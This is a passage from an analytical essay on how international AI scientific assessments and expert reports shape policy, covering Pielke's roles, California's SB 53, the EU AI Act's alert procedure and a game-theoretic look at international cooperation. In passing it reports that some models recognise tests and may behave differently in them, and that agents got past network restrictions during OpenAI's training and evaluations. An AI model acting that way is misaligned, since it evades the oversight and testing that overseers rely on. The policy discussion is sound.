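An accurate report can still leave a minister unsure what to do. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and notes that they rarely include a way to measure their effects. A large ministry can commission its own comparison of these instruments, but a small one may have nobody to do it. According to the same report, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The rule against recommendations is meant to respect every government's freedom to choose, but governments with their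 own experts benefit most from it.

Another argument for recommending policies is that it is more honest about the authors' political values. Authors have these values whether or not they recommend anything, and because of inductive risk, the values can affect which findings they state. Readers are more likely to notice an open recommendation, and so be able to reject it, than a preference expressed through a word such as "critical" or "balanced".

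Even people who want a neutral panel tend to ask it for judgements. Morse and colleagues wanted the UN Panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden", yet they suggested that one working group propose thresholds for evaluating risk and a second examine best practices for training workers. Setting a threshold for acceptable risk means deciding how much danger is too much, which isn't a technical question.

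Still, knowing how AI models work doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. Time was also short. Ressa said that the 40 members wrote their first report in about a month and a half. If they had also had to agree on recommendations, they would probably have spent much of that time bargaining over them.

### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offered a way out of this choice in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which distinguishes four roles that scientists can play in politics. Suppose a minister is considering a law requiring powerful AI models to be tested before release. A "pure scientist" publishes research on how models behave in tests and takes no part in the decision. A "science arbiter" answers the minister's factual questions, such as how often models notice that they are being tested. An "issue advocate" argues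 for or against the law. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" explains a range of options, including some the minister had not considered, and lets her choose.

Pielke thought all four roles were legitimate, and that the right one depended on the circumstances. When people share a goal and the science is fairly certain, an arbiter is enough. When they disagree about values and the science is uncertain, as with most questions about AI, scientists who take part have to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. He mainly criticized "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim to report only the facts while using them to promote a policy. He also thought committees were better suited to honest brokering than individuals, because few people can fairly present options they dislike.

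The Safety Report's rule of neutrality best fits the role of arbiter. The UN Panel's rule allows its members to act as honest brokers, but they have done little of this so far. A minister who learns that 40 types of instrument exist can't choose between them without a comparison of what they do. The sentence that favours a UN platform without citing a source is closer to stealth advocacy, though probably unintentionally.

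### Mapping several policies

*Cartography of Pathways* (2015), by the economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch, describes how a scientific assessment could make this comparison. Edenhofer had just co-chaired the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation. In their model, scientists map several possible policies and the likely consequences of each, including side effects and costs. Governments and the public then choose a policy.

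Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people may change their goals once they see the effects of pursuing them. A government that plans to replace petrol with fuel from crops, for example, may reconsider when it learns that food prices would rise. They therefore reject the common view that politicians should first choose a goal and then ask scientists how to reach it. They also argue that researchers should study what happens after a government adopts a policy, and use the results to correct the map.

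The table below shows how part of such a map might look for tests before release. Most of the evidence comes from the two AI reports, and the last column gives the value judgement that would favour each policy.

| Policy | In its favour | Against it | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide how to test | In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons | Developers design the tests and set their own limits | A government that fears slower progress more than a missed danger |
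| The law requires developers to test and publish the results | Outsiders can compare companies and question their methods | Some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them | A government that wants more information but little delay |
| Independent testers must approve each release | Medicines and aircraft already undergo independent assessment | Few countries have the experts, and delays may hurt small companies most | A government that thinks a missed danger is much worse than a delay |
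| Developers release freely, then monitor use and report incidents | Monitoring shows how a model behaves with real users | Harm may come first, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded | A government that expects most mistakes to be reversible |

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident shows what a map of policies can add. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents got past network restrictions during OpenAI's own training and evaluations, between May and July 2026. A law about release would have applied too late. The incident therefore adds a fifth policy, supervision of how companies train and test their models. A minister who began by asking how to control releases might decide that she should have asked about training and testing instead. If the Panel had simply recommended in the spring that companies test models before release, she would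 have had less reason to reconsider.

Mapping the policy options has weaknesses too. Somebody has to choose which policies to include, and leaving out "pass no new law" or "ban the largest models" could be as political as recommending a policy. Morse and colleagues suggested that the UN Panel's reports should include "all credible positions". That would help, but the Panel's members would still have to decide which positions were credible.

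The larger problem is that there is little evidence about how well governance instruments work, so an honest account of their effects would have many gaps. It would still be worth publishing, because ministries would learn from it that the people lobbying them were partly guessing. The Panel's planned brief on governance instruments would be a good place to try this.

Mapping doesn't remove politics, as Edenhofer knew from experience. His was the IPCC report from whose summary governments removed the income figures.

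### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

Those who want the reports to abstain often assume that people trust scientists less when they take sides. Experiments support this only in part.

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, an experiment with 1,235 US adults. Each read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only gave information, one called for action on climate change in general, and two called for specific policies, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear power plants. Readers found the scientist less credible when he called for more nuclear plants, but about equally credible in the other five versions. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between versions.

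The particular policy seems to have mattered more than the act of recommending one. But each version had only about 200 readers. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects a drop in ratings of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), so the study could have missed a smaller drop caused by advocacy.

In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang found much greater harm. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed more than 4,000 Americans a message about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement sharply reduced trust in *Nature* and cut requests for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines by more than a third. It also reduced their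 trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

In a 2024 study, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts modelled on real ones. Respondents found politically neutral academics the most credible. The stronger an academic's political views, on the left or the right, the less credible respondents found the academic and the research, and the less they wanted to read it.

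Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler tested a distinction close to Pielke's in Germany, also in 2024. They compared scientists who left the political decision to others with scientists who spoke as if the evidence determined it. Their results suggest that separating the science from the decision can reduce distrust among people who dislike the policy.

People are also fairly tolerant of advocacy by scientists in principle. In the 68-country survey of trust in scientists, 52% of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists should not advocate specific policies. But people who approve of advocacy in general can still lose trust in a scientist who advocates a policy they oppose.

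It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a panel. Kotcher's scientist spoke only for himself, whereas a recommendation from 40 experts in 37 countries would be harder to dismiss as one person's politics. *Nature* is the closer comparison because it is an institution, and the damage from its endorsement spread to scientists who had nothing to do with it. However, backing a presidential candidate is far more partisan than recommending, say, that companies report serious incidents. The experiments also tested only ordinary citizens in one country. The Panel has to write for officials in both Brussels and Washington, and a policy that seems harmless in Brussels might look partisan in Washington.

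Recommending widely accepted measures would probably do little harm to the reports' credibility, but taking a side in a partisan dispute could badly damage it, mostly among the governments that most need persuading.

### Bengio's two roles

The rules restrict what the reports may recommend but don't restrict what their authors say elsewhere. In August 2024, between the interim and the first full edition of the Safety Report, Bengio signed a letter supporting SB 1047, the disputed Californian bill on AI safety. In October 2025, while the second edition was in preparation, he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In Pielke's terms, he acts as an issue advocate when he signs such statements and as an arbiter or honest broker in the reports.

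Bengio is open about this. When the AFP reporter asked about the limits of abstaining, he answered that he and Ressa were both active in policy debates outside the Panel, and that scientists "have to get involved". Ressa sometimes says when she is not speaking as chair. When asked about concentrated power, she said that she was speaking "not as a panel chair", but a short news clip could easily omit that qualification.

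This arrangement is defensible because almost everyone who knows enough to chair such a report will have an opinion about what governments should do, and a rule against stating it would drive many of them away. Because Bengio states his views openly, readers also know which passages to check for bias, which they would not know if he held the same views privately.

But the Chair of the Safety Report also makes the final decision on its wording. If two writers disagreed about how strong the evidence is that developers could lose control of their systems, Bengio, who has campaigned on that danger, would settle the dispute. Even if he settled it fairly, a government that opposed SB 1047 might not believe that he had.

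The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy treats a strongly held opinion as a bias, not a conflict of interest, and addresses bias by requiring a team with a range of views. The Safety Report has such a team. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares much of Bengio's alarm, and Arvind Narayanan, who is more sceptical of it. But advisers can't overrule Bengio as Chair, so it would help if somebody else had final approval of passages closely related to his public campaigns.

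Both Co-Chairs of the UN Panel, Ressa and Bengio, have publicly supported international limits on AI. In September 2025 Ressa announced at the UN the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Bengio signed it. When the Panel assesses evidence on such limits, a Vice-Chair or another member who has not taken a public position on them would be a better choice to lead the discussion.

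### Two reports that did recommend policies

The UN Panel exists because an earlier body was free to make recommendations. Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" on international governance. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations. The first was an independent scientific panel with an annual report, and the second was a policy dialogue between governments. The others included an exchange for technical standards, a global fund and an AI office within the UN. The members also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

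Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact within days of the final report, too soon for that report alone to have persuaded them. The Advisory Body had published an interim report in December 2023, and drafts of the Compact already included the panel by the following spring. The Advisory Body's members had influence because they offered proposals while governments were still negotiating, and because the proposals would cost little and committed no government to regulating anything.

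The Panel and its predecessor, the Advisory Body, are closer than their mandates suggest. The Panel's phrase "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" comes from the Advisory Body's disclaimer, where it covered recommendations as well as findings. The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, but its members mildly support one of the Advisory Body's when they write that a global fund for AI "may help" countries to build up their own capacity.

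The other example had a very different result. In 2022 the US State Department commissioned a small company, Gladstone AI, to study the national security risks of advanced AI. The company interviewed more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI developers, and delivered its "action plan" in February 2024. It warned of catastrophic risks from AI used as a weapon and from loss of control. Its recommendations included a new federal agency, a legal limit on the computing power developers could use to train a model without permission, and possible criminal penalties for publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

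The report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the US government. Congress did not create the agency or set the limit that the report proposed. The boldest proposals attracted much of the public attention, and critics could attack them without addressing the findings from the interviews. Many interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders could not easily check the evidence.

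These two cases can't show whether recommending policies makes a report more influential, because they differ in almost everything else. The Advisory Body asked governments to set up meetings and committees that most of them already wanted, while Gladstone asked Congress to restrict some of the country's richest companies. Reports can also make milder recommendations. The expert report commissioned by California's governor, for example, proposed principles for AI policy without backing a particular bill.

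## What have lawmakers and regulators done with the reports?

Lawmakers have quoted the Safety Report and adopted some of its categories, but it is hard to show that any law would be different without it. The best-documented case of an expert report influencing an AI law is in California, where the governor commissioned a separate report and later signed a bill based partly on it.

### Three ways of using research

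The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who spent years studying what officials do with research, concluded in 1977 that they use it less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*). *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) set out seven meanings of research "use", which later researchers usually reduce to three.

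Instrumental use means acting on a finding. Suppose a minister plans to require watermarks on AI-generated images, reads in a report that people can easily remove them, and drops the plan. To show that the report caused this, a researcher would want drafts of the plan from before and after she read it, and some evidence that nothing else changed her mind.

Conceptual use means that a report changes how someone understands a problem. The minister might stop asking whether a model can explain how to make a poison and start asking how much it adds to what a search engine already offers. The evidence would be new questions or categories in her speeches and bills, preferably in wording distinctive enough to trace to the report.

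Symbolic use means citing research to justify a choice already made. The signs are a decision that came before the report or a minister who quotes only the convenient parts. Governments can also commission a report to delay a decision, which Weiss called tactical use.

A citation alone doesn't show which of these took place, since people sometimes cite reports they haven't read. They also act on some reports without citing them. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the notion of use "elusive".

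### Who wrote the California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Bengio had supported. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, all overseen by a new state board. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints much of his veto message. In it, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

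He then asked three academics for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The governor signed a narrower bill a year later, which suggests that he was not just stalling. At the time, though, his request could have looked like tactical use, since a study let him reject a safety bill without appearing to oppose safety.

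The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, who had argued for a high standard of evidence during the fight over SB 1047, was one of its two lead writers. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan were among the reviewers of the draft.

That draft came out on 18 March 2025, with an online form for comments. It drew more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, published on 17 June, lists the changes section by section. It adds a discussion of whether compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and more on protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. It also recommends that the state start with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that officials do not receive more reports than they can handle.

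Many laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some commenters on the draft report thought such thresholds necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The final version moved towards the second group's position, with stronger criticism of any threshold based on computing power alone.

The overall effect of the comments is harder to judge. The authors attribute their revisions to feedback, further review and rapid changes in AI, but don't say which changes came from which. For example, they added paragraphs on new evidence of risk that cite company documents from April and May, and they may have done so without prompting from anyone who commented on the March draft. They also promised commenters privacy, so readers can't match a change to the person who asked for it. The IPCC publishes its comments, which makes such matching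 possible.

Bommasani and colleagues offered eight principles without arguing for or against any bill. Their motto was "trust but verify", which meant using what developers know about their models while letting outsiders check it. A principle such as "protect whistleblowers" is advice, which the Safety Report is not allowed to give, but it still left legislators to decide whom to protect and from what.

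### The eight principles and SB 53

On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows what the law does about each principle.

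| Principle | What SB 53 does | Where it differs or falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Balance benefits against material risks | Deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Its opening findings repeat the principle almost word for word |
| Use many kinds of evidence, including history and simulations | Covers harms that have not happened yet; a state department must review new evidence every year | Sets no standard for what counts as evidence |
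| Take care over early design choices | Large developers must describe how they manage risks from models they use internally | Does not regulate how anyone designs a model |
| Combine industry's expertise with independent checks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers write the framework themselves, and nobody independent has to check it |
| Increase transparency | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model | Leaves out some of the suggested subjects, such as how developers obtain data |
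| Protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluation and share information | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Requires no audits and does not protect contractors or outside researchers |
| Set up incident reporting | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public may report too | Follows the advice closely |
| Fit thresholds to their purpose and keep them adaptable | Combines computing power with revenue; a state department recommends updates every year | The authors had warned against thresholds based on company size, and only the legislature can change these |

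The closest match is in a minor provision of SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging a threshold by how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider almost exactly the same three things when it recommends new definitions. The drafters probably did not arrive at them independently.

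The most telling omission is in the law's findings, where the legislature repeated a sentence from one of the principles but left out "third-party evaluations". The original sentence listed these evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments" for transparency.

### What would California have enacted without the report?

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the draft report came out. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the text from 5 March, also before the draft, when the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the bill still did only those two things in April, three weeks after the draft report.

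The rest came in July, about three weeks after the final report. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced that Wiener's new amendments would "codify" the experts' recommendations. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed several more amendments, including yearly independent audits from 2030. Its hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), presents the audits as a way to carry out the experts' advice on third-party assessment.

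Most of what Wiener added in July had already been in SB 1047, including published safety protocols, outside audits and incident reports. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft report's principles echoed that vetoed bill. Wiener may have been waiting for a good moment to bring his own ideas back, although the timing alone would suggest that without the report California would have enacted only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

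New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required safety frameworks and incident reports, a few days before the final California report came out, so a legislature did not need California's experts to think of such a law.

The report probably mattered most through its effect on Newsom. He had vetoed the earlier bill for lack of evidence, so a bill that followed the advice of experts he had chosen was much harder for him to veto. A speaker for the bill also told a September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to a CalMatters transcript.

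Without the report, California would therefore most likely have enacted the whistleblower protections and CalCompute in 2025, and the transparency rules would have failed or faced another veto. This is a guess, and Newsom might have signed a narrow bill anyway, if only because Congress had passed no comparable law.

### What the legislature left out

The final amendments removed much of the verification called for by "trust but verify". In early September Wiener dropped the audits and the protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would now send assessments of the models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services confidentially, instead of publishing them.

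In *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for these changes. Wiener could not recall the details, and his staff would not give names. Encode's vice president of political affairs said that AI companies had pressed the senator's team about the harm whistleblowers might do to them. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had held talks with TechNet, an industry association, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill.

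The newspaper is less reliable on what the experts had wanted. It reports that they recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote only that broader coverage "may provide stronger accountability benefits but also imposes greater cost". Wiener could include contractors or leave them out without contradicting that sentence, so it could not protect their coverage against lobbying.

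Dropping the audits departed more clearly from the authors' advice. They had called third-party assessment "essential" because developers do not fully understand their own models and have a commercial interest in the results.

### How each side quoted the report

Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 cited the report. This is good evidence that the report had authority in Sacramento, though it does little to show that it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice, and added that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. The Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law built on the experts' recommendations. The three academics who had led the report were more restrained in the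 same announcement, writing that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report to oppose the bill. They cited its warning that small companies can build risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, so a revenue threshold might miss them. This was a fair use of the passage, though the associations acknowledged they had made the same argument against SB 1047, before the report existed. The objection only partly applies to the final law, which requires small developers of frontier models to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but not to publish a safety framework.

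They were less fair about disclosure. They objected to sending the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal models, and claimed that the experts "warn against this level of disclosure". But the passage they quoted is about making specific vulnerabilities public. On the next page, Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk" if it keeps the information secure.

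The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is better evidence of conceptual use. It begins its discussion of scope with the report's question about the marginal risk of AI models. The law accordingly excludes harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere. But SB 1047 had contained a similar exclusion, so the report may have given the legislature a better reason for a rule that Wiener had already proposed.

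### Where the Safety Report appears

The Safety Report reached California's legislature partly through the governor's experts. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly based their account of AI's capabilities and risks on the January 2025 edition. They took from it the evidence dilemma and the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In response to the dilemma, they proposed adopting policies that produce more evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

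Some of this language is in the law. Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence as unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". In the findings of SB 53, lawmakers warn of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the examples. They name the California report but not the Safety Report, and they leave out jobs and the whole category of systemic risks, which fits a law about sudden disasters.

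California legislative staff cited the Safety Report by name. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma at the start of the committee's July analysis, right after noting critics' view that there was too little evidence to regulate. The September analysis cites the report more than six times, sometimes with page numbers.

These references show that somebody consulted the Safety Report, but not always directly. The September summary of its three kinds of risk follows the California report's wording so closely that the committee's staff probably copied it from there. Second-hand use is normal in a busy legislature, but it can change details. The analysis lists "workforce displacement" among risks that have already had real effects, whereas the Safety Report, according to Bommasani and colleagues, put large-scale effects on jobs among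 the risks whose evidence was still unclear. Both can be true if only a few people have lost their jobs so far, but a legislator would not learn from the analysis that the larger claim was in doubt.

In Europe, the clearest link between the Safety Report and regulation is the people who worked on both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full Safety Report, was one of his vice-chairs.

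The code requires companies with the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report covers all four, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the code. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the interim Safety Report, and the Act's preamble already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. Bengio would also have brought much the same knowledge to the code if he had never chaired the report.

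### New York and Illinois

A report can also affect a state's law indirectly, when that state copies a law the report influenced. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after OpenAI and a political fund backed by technology investors had lobbied her to align it with California's SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press, which cites the magazine City & State, she sent legislators a draft that replaced their entire bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from the California law. The sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions.

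The bill that New York's legislature passed had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules. The final law, a compromise, lowered the limit to $1 million, the same as California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's legislators wrote their own bill without California's experts, then came under pressure to accept a text based partly on those experts' work. The companies that lobbied for this wanted one set of rules, preferably a mild one, and the content of the California report was at most a small part of their reason.

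Illinois went further than California on audits. Its law of July 2026 is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Bommasani and colleagues may have strengthened support for the principle, which California's legislature left out, but they did not introduce it. They mention bills with yearly audits that were already under discussion in Illinois and New York when they wrote.

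The federal government has been less receptive to such laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

Governments are free to ignore everything in the Safety Report, the UN Panel's reports and the California report. SB 53 creates a slightly stronger duty, because the Department of Technology has to send the legislature its recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027, though the legislature is free to ignore those too. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly.

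The EU's AI Act gives scientists a more formal role through a scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the European Commission. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Bommasani and colleagues mention qualified alerts as a way to catch dangerous models that fall below a fixed threshold.

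Suppose a small company releases a model trained with less computing power than that, and members of the panel find that it can break into hospital networks across Europe. The procedure, set out mainly in Articles 90 to 93 of the Act, would go as follows.

1. The panel decides whether it has "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. If it needs information from the company, it can ask the Commission to request it.
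2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, with a contact at the company, the facts and its reasons for concern.
3. The Commission informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may start to investigate.
4. It may demand documents from the company. It may also have the model tested, and can appoint outside experts to do this, including members of the panel.
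5. It may designate the model as one with systemic risk. The company then has to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.
6. If testing gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

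The Commission "may" act at each of these stages but doesn't have to, so the panel can't force an investigation or a recall. But an alert is harder to ignore than a chapter in a report, because it concerns one model, goes to an office that can act on it, and reaches 27 governments. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is sensible when the immediate result is an inquiry. The standard rises as the consequences for the company become more serious.

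A panel with this much influence over individual companies needs stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The Act requires the panel's members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so the UN Panel's members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft would not qualify. Members must also declare their interests publicly, which the UN Panel does not require.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so the procedure has had little time to be tested. No alert appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert and a company under investigation would have little reason to announce it.

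## Do the reports help countries act together?

Diplomats cite the two reports and have adopted some of their terms, but no international commitment on AI so far clearly depends on either. Shared evidence helps most when countries disagree about the facts, and much less when their governments accept the same facts but still expect to gain by racing ahead of each other.

### What shared evidence can do

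A scientific assessment can narrow a dispute between countries. Many people have proposed treaties to regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared these proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposers differ partly in how much danger they would tolerate and partly in what they think models trained with a given amount of computing power can do. Negotiators who accepted the same assessment would disagree less about what the models can do.

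Governments without their own experts also gain a source they can consult. António Guterres noted in November that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If American and Chinese officials give a delegate from one of these countries different accounts of the same technology, she can check both against a text that neither government controls.

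The people who work on a report may matter as much as its text. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. They gain influence when governments facing a technical problem ask them for advice or give them jobs. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that environmental rules would hold back its development, but it became more supportive after marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in its government.

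The Safety Report brings together government nominees who can take what they learn back to their ministries. The UN Panel fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community less well, because the UN chose its members for their variety and they need not share a policy goal. Members can agree on a text and then give their governments opposite advice.

The staff of government institutes that test AI models are closer to the kind of community Haas described. They use similar methods and meet through an international network, which began in 2024 without China. Such a community could help its members' governments cooperate with each other but do little for their relations with China.

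### When countries agree on the facts

In an example with invented numbers, two rival countries, A and B, can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. A country that races gains 6 units of wealth and military advantage, but its racing also creates a risk of disaster that leaves each country 4 units worse off. Both governments accept these numbers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
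| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −4, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing, since 2 is more than 0. If B races, A still does better by racing, since −2 is more than −4. The same is true for B. So both race, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and another report confirming the numbers would not change either side's best choice.

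A report that changed the numbers might help. Let c be the cost that one country's racing imposes on each of the two. Racing pays for a country, whatever the other does, as long as c is less than 6. If both race, each gets 6 − 2c, which is worse than mutual restraint once c is more than 3. So there are three cases:

- If c is below 3, both countries do better when both race, and they have no reason to want an agreement.
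- If c is between 3 and 6, both would gain from an agreement, but each would also gain by breaking it.
- If c is above 6, each country does better by holding back, even if the other races.

If a report raised both governments' estimate of c from 1 to 4, they would learn that they needed an agreement, but neither would have a reason to stop first. If the estimate rose to 7, each would stop even without an agreement.

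In the middle case, something besides evidence has to change the payoffs. With c at 4, a penalty of 3 units would reduce the gain from racing alone from 2 to −1, provided each country could tell when the other was cheating. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could order developers to pause. Scientists could advise on whether such audits would detect cheating, but at present they could promise little, because tests cannot yet show that an AI model is safe.

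Real governments have more options than those in the example. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward the other for restraint or retaliate if it races. They also disagree about c. An official may choose to race because they think the danger is slight, and a good report could change that belief. The example shows only that agreement on the facts isn't enough.

### Why ozone was easier

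The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the usual example of science helping governments cooperate. Chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. About 150 scientists completed an international assessment in 1986. The following year, two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

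Assessments mattered even more afterwards. The treaty requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, using the findings of expert panels. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the panels on technology, in which engineers from industry worked out which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

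Countries also had unusually strong incentives to act. According to official American figures, the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs even if no other country acted. In the two-country example, c was above 6. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries to comply.

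Countries had weaker incentives to act together on climate change. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the 1992 climate convention, but global emissions kept rising. At a summit in Katowice in December 2018, four large oil producers, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Their delegates had accepted the report's summary line by line two months earlier.

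| Condition | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the problem | A few chemical companies made most CFCs | Almost every business and household | A few companies lead, with others some months behind |
| Substitutes | Industry found them for most uses within years | Available for many uses, at varying cost | Smaller models suit many tasks but give no strategic lead |
| Whether outsiders can measure it | Yes, from satellites and the ground | Yes | Only in part, because companies hold much of the data |
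| Whether acting alone pays | Yes, for the United States | Seldom | Leading governments mostly behave as if it doesn't |
| Military value | Little | Indirect | High |

AI resembles ozone-depleting chemicals mainly in having few producers, which would make a treaty easier to enforce. The incentives countries face are closer to those on climate change, and AI's military value makes cooperation even harder. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

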